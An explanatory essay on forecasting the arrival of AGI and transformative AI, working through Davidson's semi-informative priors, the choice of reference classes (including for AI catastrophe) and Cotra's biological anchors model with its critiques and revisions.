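Suppose someone starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Under these three values, the probability of 64 years without AGI is 12%, 61% and 94% respectively. Multiplying the equal weights by these figures and rescaling to total 100% gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. The most optimistic value, 1/10, loses most of its influence. The combined probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

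Forecasters have to update the weights. Davidson illustrates why with Alex, who gives equal odds to a button making a sound on half of all presses and to it never making one. If Alex refuses to change those weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, however many silent presses came before. His chance of hearing at least one sound in three presses is then 58%. But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never works, so his chance of hearing a sound can't be more than 50%.

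The same method can account for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave that possibility a 10% probability and put the other 90% on the version with *N* = 300. After 70 years of failure, the probability that AGI is impossible would have risen to only 12%. If they had used Laplace's rule instead of that version, it would have risen to 89%.

| Input | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
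|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson says he set the weights by intuition. The low end of his 1% to 18% range combines several pessimistic choices and the high end several optimistic ones, so the range isn't a statistical confidence interval. He encourages readers to put in their own choices.

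### Six more years without AGI

Assume again that AGI in Davidson's sense doesn't exist at the end of 2026. There are now 70 failures. With *N* = 300, calendar-year trials and one virtual success, the yearly chance of AGI has moved from 1/364 to 1/370. The forecast for 2036 has moved as follows:

$$\frac{16}{300 + 64 + 16 - 1} = \frac{16}{379} = 4.2\% \qquad \frac{10}{300 + 70 + 10 - 1} = \frac{10}{379} = 2.6\%$$

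Nearly all of this drop comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. The chance of AGI within ten years was 2.68% at the end of 2020 and is 2.64% now.

Like Laplace's rule, the calendar-year model doesn't account for the rapid progress AI made in those six years, so it would give the same 2.6% if AI hadn't improved at all since GPT-3.

The two denominators are equal because each passing year subtracts one from *m* and adds one to *n*. With one virtual success, the six failures therefore multiply the forecast for 2036 by 10/16, whatever the first-trial probability. The forecast falls from 12% to 7.8% with a first-trial probability of 1/50, and from 0.52% to 0.32% with 1/3000. The first forecast is still 24 times the second, as it was in 2020.

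In 2021, Davidson did a similar calculation with his full weighted model for readers who thought they could already rule out AGI before the end of 2025. The central estimate fell from 8% to 4.6%.

The compute version also changes little, even though the computation used for training has grown since GPT-3. In the version with *N* = 300, each tenfold increase counts for about as much as 11 typical years of research. If the largest training run now uses a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3 did, that adds 33 years of failure instead of six, but the chance that the next tenfold increase produces AGI falls only from 2.2% to 2.0%. The exact growth since 2020 hardly matters, since the chance is 2.1% if it was a hundredfold and still 2.0% if it was ten-thousandfold.

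Future growth matters much more. If the largest run grows another thousandfold by 2036, this version gives a 5.9% chance of AGI by then. A thousandfold increase since 2020 would also mean that most of the growth Davidson's $100 million projection allowed by 2036 had already happened with ten years left.

Two of his other compute versions start counting at 10²¹ operations, roughly what it would take to run a human brain for two weeks. One gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. The other gives it an 80% chance by that point, spread evenly over the twenty tenfold increases from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹.

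| Compute version | Chance from the next tenfold increase, at GPT-3's level | The same, after a thousandfold increase without AGI | Chance by 2036 with another thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* = 300, counting from 1956 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Even chance by 10⁴¹ operations | 4.3% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| 80% spread evenly from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ | 4.5% | 5.2% | 15.5% |

In the last version, each tenfold increase in computation that doesn't produce AGI makes AGI more likely at the next step, because fewer steps remain before 10⁴¹ and each gets a larger share of the probability. Two people could therefore update in opposite directions after the same thousandfold increase without AGI, depending on whether they think some particular amount of computation would probably be enough.

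### Objections and replies

Davidson agrees that it's unrealistic to model AI research as a series of trials with a constant chance of success. AGI presumably requires many steps that build on each other, so it was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. He answers this objection in the report and at greater length in his reply to two of his reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

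One of Davidson's answers is a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements. He kept the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25%, as it is when *N* = 300. The forecast for 2036 then rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because AGI became less likely in the early years, so it had to be more likely in later ones to keep the same total. But this modest effect depends on assuming that we don't know how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that three independent ones were missing after 64 years of work on each, the forecast would be only 0.8%, even with Laplace's high first-trial probability.

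Davidson's other main answer, in Appendix 12, does not use trials. The four inputs produce a probability distribution over how many years, researcher-years or operations AGI will take, and a forecaster can adopt that distribution directly without believing that anything like a trial happened. Davidson argues that another reasonable distribution reflecting the same views about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort will grow would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. With *N* = 300, for example, a constant yearly chance gives 5.2% instead of 4.2%.

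Davidson calls this argument inconclusive, and he makes an exception for cases where AGI will very probably exist by a certain point. That exception covers the version above in which failure raises the chance of AGI. The appendix also takes the inputs as given, though the first-trial probability alone can change the answer by a factor of 24.

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, made a more basic objection, arguing that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and called the approach "useless". Davidson's framework has a good answer to the first point, because the length of a trial can change without changing the forecast. If a trial is a month, a first-trial probability of 1/3,589 gives the same even chance of AGI within 299 years and the same 4.2% chance by 2036. The second point is harder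 to answer, because a forecaster still has to justify putting the even chance at 299 years rather than 99 or 999.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, thought the report was the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He was uncomfortable with averaging many distributions into one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both get a 50% probability of heads, but we are much more confident in the first estimate. Halpern would have kept all the distributions, given each a weight, and used a decision rule that limits how much one might regret the choice.

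Davidson replied that he had started with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require a model of what people could do about AGI. He gave an example where the choice of rule matters. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four out of five equally weighted distributions put AGI far off. Investing is therefore worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret does invest, because they would lose at most 1 by investing and could lose 2 by not investing.

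Halpern also worried about events that change the chance of success along the way, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from building AGI first. Davidson accepted that his report probably leaves out considerations nobody has thought of, and said readers should treat it as one perspective among several.

The economist Robin Hanson opens *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by saying that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while other papers scatter key assumptions throughout and force readers to dig for them. Davidson's report, published a few months later, gives the four inputs and the main weights in its summary. However, half of the central estimate's weight on computation depends on a figure for the whole of evolution, which readers learn only from an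 appendix.

### Adding the evidence that the model leaves out

Davidson intended his result as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence. He thought the gap between 2021's AI systems and AGI should lower the forecast for the next few years, though that argument has since weakened. Expert surveys and a draft forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, based on the computation AI might need, pointed to somewhat higher probabilities. Economic history could raise or lower the forecast. Income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which counts against a sudden acceleration, but several models of world output over the very long run predict one this century.

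He didn't say how large these adjustments should be, but we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence a given conclusion requires. Suppose someone starts from the calendar-year forecast of 2.6% for AGI by 2036 and ends up at 50%. They must believe that their other evidence is 37 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. They would need a ratio of only 17 if they started from a first-trial probability of 1/100, and 107 if they started from 1/1000.

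They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Davidson admits that his isolated forecaster knows that AI would become a serious scientific field and keep AGI as a central aim, which nobody knew in 1956. That fact already supports the choice of 1/300, so they can't also use it as evidence for moving the forecast away from 2.6%.

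## Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, and AGI belongs to many such groups. Davidson chose his first-trial probability by looking at how long comparable achievements had taken, so the probability depends on which achievements count as comparable.

### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described this problem in his nineteenth-century book *The Logic of Chance*. He asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to live to 61. Suppose that 80% of Englishmen aged fifty live that long, but only 20% of people with tuberculosis do. Both figures are correct, and he belongs to both groups. We could look only at fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, but there may be few records of them. He may also be a farmer whose parents lived to ninety, and if we keep adding details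 like these, we end up with a class that contains only John Smith and has no survival rate.

Alan Hájek, one of Davidson's reviewers, argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives people real guidance, although philosophers usually treat it as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. A subjective Bayesian can avoid the problem by permitting any consistent prior, but then the theory doesn't explain why anyone should act on one prior rather than another.

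Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears once we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. The 80% is John Smith's chance given that he is an Englishman of fifty, and the 20% is his chance given that he has tuberculosis, so the two don't conflict. But an insurer still has to set one price for his policy, and Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which probability to rely on.

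### Four classes for AGI

Davidson used four reference classes, which he picked because he could get a rough number out of each. He considers the argument based on each one fairly weak.

The class he finds most relevant is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. The 11 successes he lists took a median of 75 years, which at face value corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. But a list of successes leaves out the failures, so his conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of research. His optimistic estimate of 1/50 gives it a 50% chance within 50 years. He also sets a lower limit of 1/3000, because he thinks such a field has more than a 3% chance of achieving a central aim within a century.

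Since the median is 75 years, at least six of the 11 projects succeeded within a century. For these to be only a quarter of all comparable projects, as the conservative estimate implies, there would have to be at least 24 in total, so the list would be missing at least 13 that took longer or never succeeded. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody counted the missing projects.

Davidson checks his method by applying it to the class of ambitious technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020, to see whether it predicts implausibly many breakthroughs. He supposes that ten of them were potentially transformative and expects fewer than 0.5 of these to arrive in a decade. If people have worked on each for as long as on AI, a first-trial probability of 1/100 predicts about 0.6 arrivals per decade, which is slightly too many. He therefore takes 1/100 as an upper limit, or 1/300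 for someone who expects fewer than 0.25 arrivals. He thinks the check is highly relevant in principle but gives very little weight to the numbers, and both the ten and the 0.5 are his own judgements.

One reference class is developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes that there have been two in history, and the usual candidates are farming and industrialisation. Two in roughly 10,000 years gives a yearly chance of 1/5000, which implies a 0.2% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026. Davidson instead assumes that the chance in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Because progress is much faster now, he gets a yearly chance of 1/130. This is an upper limit for AGI, since other things could also transform work. He calls the class somewhat informative but warns that it may contain no development as important as AGI would be.

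The figure for mathematical conjectures has the best data behind it. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group estimated what share was still unsolved after any given number of years. The results closely fit a constant yearly chance of a solution, with half of all conjectures solved within 117 years:

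$$\text{yearly chance} = \frac{\ln 2}{117} \approx \frac{1}{170}$$

Bergal lists several possible biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make it too long. Davidson considers conjectures the least informative of the four reference classes because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

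A constant yearly chance also fits poorly with his formula, in which every failure lowers the estimate. If the chance were constant, a conjecture that has gone unproved for 70 years would be as likely to be proved next year as a new one. For the ten years after 2026, a constant chance of 1/170 per year gives a 5.7% probability of AGI, while his formula starting from 1/170 gives 4.0%.

This table shows the forecast for AGI by the end of 2036 from each class alone, using his formula with one virtual success and a 1956 start. The forecasts in the last column are conditional on AGI not existing at the end of 2026.

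| Reference class | First-trial probability | Forecast from end of 2020 | Forecast from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies a field is trying to build, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| The same, conservative | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| The same, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.52% | 0.32% |
| Technologies being pursued in 2020, upper limit | 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work, upper limit | 1/130 | 7.7% | 4.8% |
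| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Relying only on conjectures gives a slightly higher forecast than relying only on the conservative reading of past technologies. The choice between readings of past technologies changes the forecast far more, so people who agree on a reference class can still reach different forecasts.

Considering more reference classes would widen the range of estimates. Davidson's reviewers suggested a class of wildly ambitious goals people have had since ancient times, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last of these. One success among six goals over about 2,500 years gives a yearly chance of roughly 1/15,000 per goal, which would put the probability of AGI by 2036 below 0.1%.

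They also suggested measuring the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. About a century passed between Charles Babbage's designs and Alan Turing's work on computers, which points to a first-trial probability of 1/100. For the aeroplane, it took more than 2,000 years to get from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson says he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these alternatives would suggest if someone worked them out properly.

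### Can a class expire?

A base rate is a good guide only while the process that produced it continues. The half-life of 117 years reflects how fast human mathematicians solved open problems, and in 2026 AI began solving them much faster.

In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the solution took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing.

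In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

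These results are very hard to reconcile with the old rate. At 1/170 a year, we would expect about 24 of 4,000 problems to be solved in a year, and the October release contained full solutions to about 234. That comparison is rough, because OpenAI's problems aren't the ones on Wikipedia and may have been easier. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are a better test. Both were among the six Millennium Prize Problems still open at the start of 2026. If each of the six had a 1/170 chance of being solved that year, the chance of at least two being solved was about 1 in 2,000.

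The old rate is therefore no longer a useful forecast for mathematics, and it isn't clear what should replace it. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted, but the remaining problems are the ones it failed on, and later models will be stronger. It is also unclear which cases belong in a new reference class. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the proof is a poor example of what either humans or AI can do alone.

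The consequences for AGI are less direct. The first-trial probability describes what was reasonable to expect in 1956. Humans did nearly all the AI research for most of the period since, so a rate based on human mathematicians could still be appropriate for those years. The years ahead are different because AI now does part of the work. If research goes 1.7 times as fast, METR's estimate for AI progress in 2026, ten calendar years contain 17 years' worth of trials, and the forecast from the conjecture class rises from 4.0% to 6.6%. With a tenfold speed-up, it rises to 29%. A forecaster who makes this adjustment and also treats the proofs as a sign that AGI is close partly counts the same evidence twice.

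Nothing in the record of conjectures up to 2020 indicated that the rate was about to change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't consistently multiply numbers. To foresee the change, someone had to argue that AI would get much better at mathematics and that this would make the historical rate irrelevant. People who expect an AI catastrophe make the same kind of argument about humanity's record of survival.

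### Rival classes for an AI catastrophe

The choice of reference class matters even more for catastrophe, because nobody has a record of comparable cases. In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while worried experts started from what happens to species when a more intelligent one arrives.

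Past technologies are one reference class that favours the sceptics. People have feared many of them, and none has caused human extinction. If we count a hundred important technologies, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of causing extinction. To get the superforecasters' 0.38%, we would have to count about 260. The best case for this class is that it has many members and that societies have repeatedly found ways to live with dangerous inventions.

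The best objection is that hardly any of these technologies could have killed everyone, and none could pursue goals of its own, so surviving them isn't much evidence that we would survive advanced AI. But if we count only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, Laplace's rule gives 25%, which mostly reflects the prior.

A commenter on the study's announcement listed other things that have never existed, such as fully automated supply chains and technology so networked that one hacker could take over all of it. The commenter thought their absence puts the burden of proof on people who predict a catastrophe. It also means that the historical record covers little of the situation those people fear.

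The reference class of failed predictions of doom groups arguments rather than events. Another commenter on the announcement wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade forecasters with good records. That is the best argument for using this class, because people who predict doom often find their own reasoning convincing.

The objection that only survivors can look back applies here too, since nobody could ever record a correct prediction of human extinction. A better objection is that the class mixes religious prophecies with technical warnings of very different quality. Warnings about disasters that leave survivors are a fairer test, and some came true, such as epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic in the years before 2020.

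The reference class that worries people most is encounters between species of unequal intelligence. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of large mammals, which died out on most continents after humans arrived. Humans didn't need to hate these animals to destroy them. This class is useful because it is based on the feature that makes advanced AI different from earlier technologies.

The main weakness of comparing AI's arrival to the arrival of humans is that the animals didn't build the humans. They couldn't choose what humans wanted, test them first or switch them off, and people may be able to do all of this with AI. The many extinctions are also not independent cases, because the same species was responsible each time. If we count the arrival of humans as one trial with a bad outcome, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next such arrival ends badly. If we instead count each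 species that humans have encountered as a trial, the rate is much lower, since most of those species are still alive. Someone who favours this reference class can reply that large animals competed with humans or were eaten by them, and that humans would be among AI's closest competitors.

### Combining classes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class lies inside another, but it doesn't tell us which class to use for an Englishman with tuberculosis if there are good statistics on Englishmen and on people with tuberculosis but none on people who are both. For AGI, requiring reliable statistics favours the class of mathematical conjectures, which Davidson thinks is the least informative.

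Edward Cheng suggested a statistical test in 2009, which a University of Kent blog post considers as a possible model for medicine. It uses Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each number it has to estimate:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of rates the model estimates, *L* is the probability it gives to the data, and a lower score is better. Suppose that 12 of 40 research projects succeeded, nine out of 20 in chemistry and three out of 20 in computing. A single rate for all 40 scores 50.9 and separate rates score 48.4, so the test favours treating the fields as different classes. With eight successes in chemistry and four in computing, it would very slightly favour a single class.

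The test makes the choice consistent, but someone still has to propose the classes and supply the data. It needs failures as well as successes, so it can't do much with a list of 11 successful technologies. AGI is also an individual case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can't solve the problem for individual cases, though they can efficiently reduce it when people make many predictions at once.

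Davidson derives a number or limit from each class, weighs them by relevance and settles on an overall range. He found no precise formula useful for this. Two of his classes give only upper limits, which don't average sensibly with estimates, and he treats even those limits as flexible. For example, his preferred range goes up to 1/100, although the class of developments that transformed work has an upper limit of 1/130.

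Even a formula would leave plenty of room for judgement. Suppose someone gives equal weight to 1/50 and 1/3000 and wants a forecast for the ten years after 2026.

| Way of combining 1/50 and 1/3000 | Combined first-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 1/98 | 5.6% |
| Take their geometric mean | 1/387 | 2.1% |
| Average 50 and 3000 | 1/1525 | 0.6% |
| Keep both and update their weights on 70 failures | Not needed | 2.5% |

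The last row uses Davidson's hyperprior method, which follows from Bayes' rule but still requires the forecaster to choose starting weights. Lowering the weight on 1/50 from 50% to 20% reduces the forecast to 1.0%, and raising it to 80% increases the forecast to 5.0%.

A forecast of catastrophe risk can depend almost entirely on the starting weight given to each reference class. Suppose the risk is 0.4% based on past technologies and 50% based on encounters between species. A forecaster who gives the species class a weight of 10% and the technology class 90% gets a risk of 5.4%. If they give the species class 1% and the technology class 99%, they get 0.9%.

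## Biological anchors: which inputs set the date

Another way to forecast transformative AI is to estimate how much computation training it would take and when someone could afford that much. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, did this for Open Philanthropy. Her anchors are biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, that she used to guess how much computation the training would need. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative.

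### How the model works

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the model treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each anchor, estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, as a probability distribution.
2. Give each anchor a weight and mix the distributions.
3. For each later year, lower the requirement to allow for better algorithms.
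4. Multiply the number of operations a dollar buys that year by the most anyone would spend on one training run.
5. Find how much of the mixed distribution lies below that amount. This is the chance that training a transformative AI is affordable by then.

Three of the six anchors start from the brain's computation and differ only in the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience, in the AI's own time, it takes to tell whether a change has made the AI better at its task. Guessing the next word gives feedback at once, while running a project can take months. For these anchors the training computation is

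$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the number of operations the AI performs per second of experience, and *H* is the horizon in seconds. The last term is the number of horizons needed to train an AI with *P* parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cotra's central values are 10¹⁶ for *F*, ten times her estimate for the brain, and 3 × 10¹⁴ for *P*. With *K* at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the AI needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ horizons. If each lasts a year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, *C* is about 2 × 10³⁸, close to her median of 10³⁸.

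| Anchor | Starting point | Median operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-based network, typical horizon 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, typical horizon 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-based network, typical horizon 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
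| Long horizon | Brain-based network, typical horizon 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | More than evolution | 10% |

In the last case, Cotra assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

### A worked example

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight in the model. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve its requirement every two years, from 3 × 10³⁴ operations in 2020 to about 5 × 10³³ in 2025. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and she expected this to double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, so it would perform 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

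The shortfall in 2025 is a factor of about 13 million, or 7.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cheaper hardware closes 0.12 of an order of magnitude a year. Spending doubles every two years and closes another 0.15, as do better algorithms. The wait is

$$\frac{7.1}{0.12 + 0.15 + 0.15} \approx 17 \text{ years}$$

which points to 2042. Two limits in the model delay this slightly. Cotra let algorithms lower this anchor's requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most, which they would do by 2040. She also capped spending at 1% of the output of the largest national economy, a limit that it would hit in about 2042. With both limits, the date is 2044. The full model uses wide distributions instead of single values and slows the growth of spending gradually, and its median is 2052.

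By the same arithmetic, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about 2.4 years while all three trends continue. An error in the growth rate changes the whole wait, so growth twice as fast would cut it from 17 years to about eight and a half. Faster growth also makes the anchors matter less, because each order of magnitude takes less time to cross.

### Judged inputs and measured inputs

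Forecasters can check the growth rates every year against chip prices, company spending and the efficiency of new algorithms, but they have no such data for the anchor weights because nobody has trained a transformative AI. Cotra says the weights depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

Cotra did use some evidence about how much computation it takes to train a transformative AI. If 10²³ operations were enough, DeepMind would have built one in 2019, when it used about that many to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft*. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷, since companies would have paid for runs of that size if they had expected large profits. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others.

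The horizon length, which she calls her biggest source of uncertainty, shows how much an input set by judgment can matter. In one of her illustrations, a fraction *q* of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. She had no measurement of *q*. If it is 0.2, the effective horizon is 4.4 years, and if it is 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. The requirement changes by a factor of about 150,000, which moves the date by about 12 years at the growth rates in the worked example.

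The model also relies on a judgment about how much less efficient AI is than the brain. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports a criticism by David Schneider-Joseph, who noticed that Cotra's reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. The model counts algorithmic progress from 2020. If the estimate really described the algorithms of 2000, and the requirement halves every two years, then the 2020 requirement would be about a thousand times too high.

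### Changing the inputs

Cotra published conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess, and a spreadsheet where readers could enter their own numbers. She also said which other weights might be defensible. For example, she gave 10% to the requirement being larger than the evolution anchor but thought someone might defend 25%. Her 2020 forecast reached a 60% probability in about 2064. Raising that weight to 25% and shrinking the others in proportion lowers the 60% to 50%, which moves the median from about 2052 to 2064.

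She was 80% confident that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, but could see how someone else might put the probability at about a third. If that person assigned the other two thirds to "none of these", the model's probability of transformative AI would never reach 50% this century, however fast computation grew.

Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the model in 2022, argued that someone who believes current methods lack an essential ingredient has little reason to change their forecast because of a calculation about computation. Suppose new data raise the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from 50% to 90% if current methods are enough, and change nothing if they aren't. Someone who is 90% sure that current methods are enough should raise their overall forecast by 36 percentage points, while someone who is only 10% sure should raise it by four.

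*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) kept Cotra's anchors and replaced the growth inputs with forecasts that superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on it to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
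| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

The most aggressive superforecaster inputs gave a date of about 2065, and the most conservative gave one after 2100. Slower growth in spending had the largest effect. The question about algorithms covered only image recognition, so it matches Cotra's input poorly.

By 2023, training runs had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives little weight to the superforecasters' long-run forecasts of hardware prices because their forecasts for 2024 and 2030 looked so wrong.

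With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer to a direct question was 3.75%. That question used a demanding definition, requiring world output to grow by more than 15% in a year, and they gave AGI a 13% chance by the same date. But much of the gap probably comes from assumptions the exercise held fixed, such as the anchors and the idea that enough computation leads to transformative AI. Hadshar thinks it unlikely that the superforecasters would have accepted all of these.

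*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) moved the date the other way, to a median of 2036. Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra. He also used the anchor weights to allow for things outside the model, such as wars, pandemics and unknown unknowns, and told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. This is reasonable for a personal forecast, but it means his weights no longer describe beliefs about how much computation is needed.

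The economist David Roodman questioned the decision to mix the anchors at all. In a 2020 review, summarised in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he points out that when two bell-shaped distributions describe the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning combines them into a single narrower one. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at 10³¹ operations and another at 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Mixing them equally gives a standard deviation of 4.6. Combining them as independent measurements gives 10³⁴·⁵ with a standard deviation of 2.1. Cotra's approach makes more sense if the anchors are rival hypotheses and only one can be right, because combining them would then give the most confidence to a value that is fairly unlikely under either.

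The evolution anchor is the roughest of the six. Cotra multiplied the about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ animals alive at any time and by 10⁴ operations per second per animal, roughly what she assumed for a nematode worm. This gave a total of 10⁴¹ operations. She thought engineers could improve on evolution, for example with smaller populations and clearer tests of ability, but she didn't lower the total, partly because it omits other computation, such as simulating the DNA of early animals. Critics object that the computation inside individual worms has no bearing on how humans became intelligent.

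If the evolution anchor were a thousand times smaller, its date in the simple calculation would move from 2078 to 2055. The overall median would hardly change, because this anchor has only 10% of the weight. The anchor matters more to people who use it as an upper limit. In that role it has a further weakness, because it treats the one evolution of intelligence we know of as typical. If only one Earth-like planet in a million produced intelligent life, repeating the process could take a million times as much computation, and observers on that planet would still see a history like ours.

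### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given it a 15% chance by 2036.

Her most important reason was that she had changed her mind about what a transformative AI had to do. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the AIs doing that research could quickly develop better ones. She therefore expected a transformative AI to need a smaller model and a shorter horizon length. She also no longer thought the first transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.

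One correction came from data. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because newer chips were faster, large companies paid less for them and programmers used more of their capacity. At the growth rates in the worked example, this accounts for about two and a half of the ten years. She attributed most of the revision to further thought and discussion, so the revision mainly shows how much the date depended on judgement.

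### Why the 2020 date now looks late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's model with six years of data. He found that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes its forecast date, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. He blamed most of the error on algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch, using later data, estimated at 200%.

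Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation to train than AlexNet had. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score but not on an AI that doesn't exist yet.

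Some sources give the time it takes to halve the computation needed for a fixed result, and others give a yearly percentage. This table converts each source's figure so that both measures are shown.

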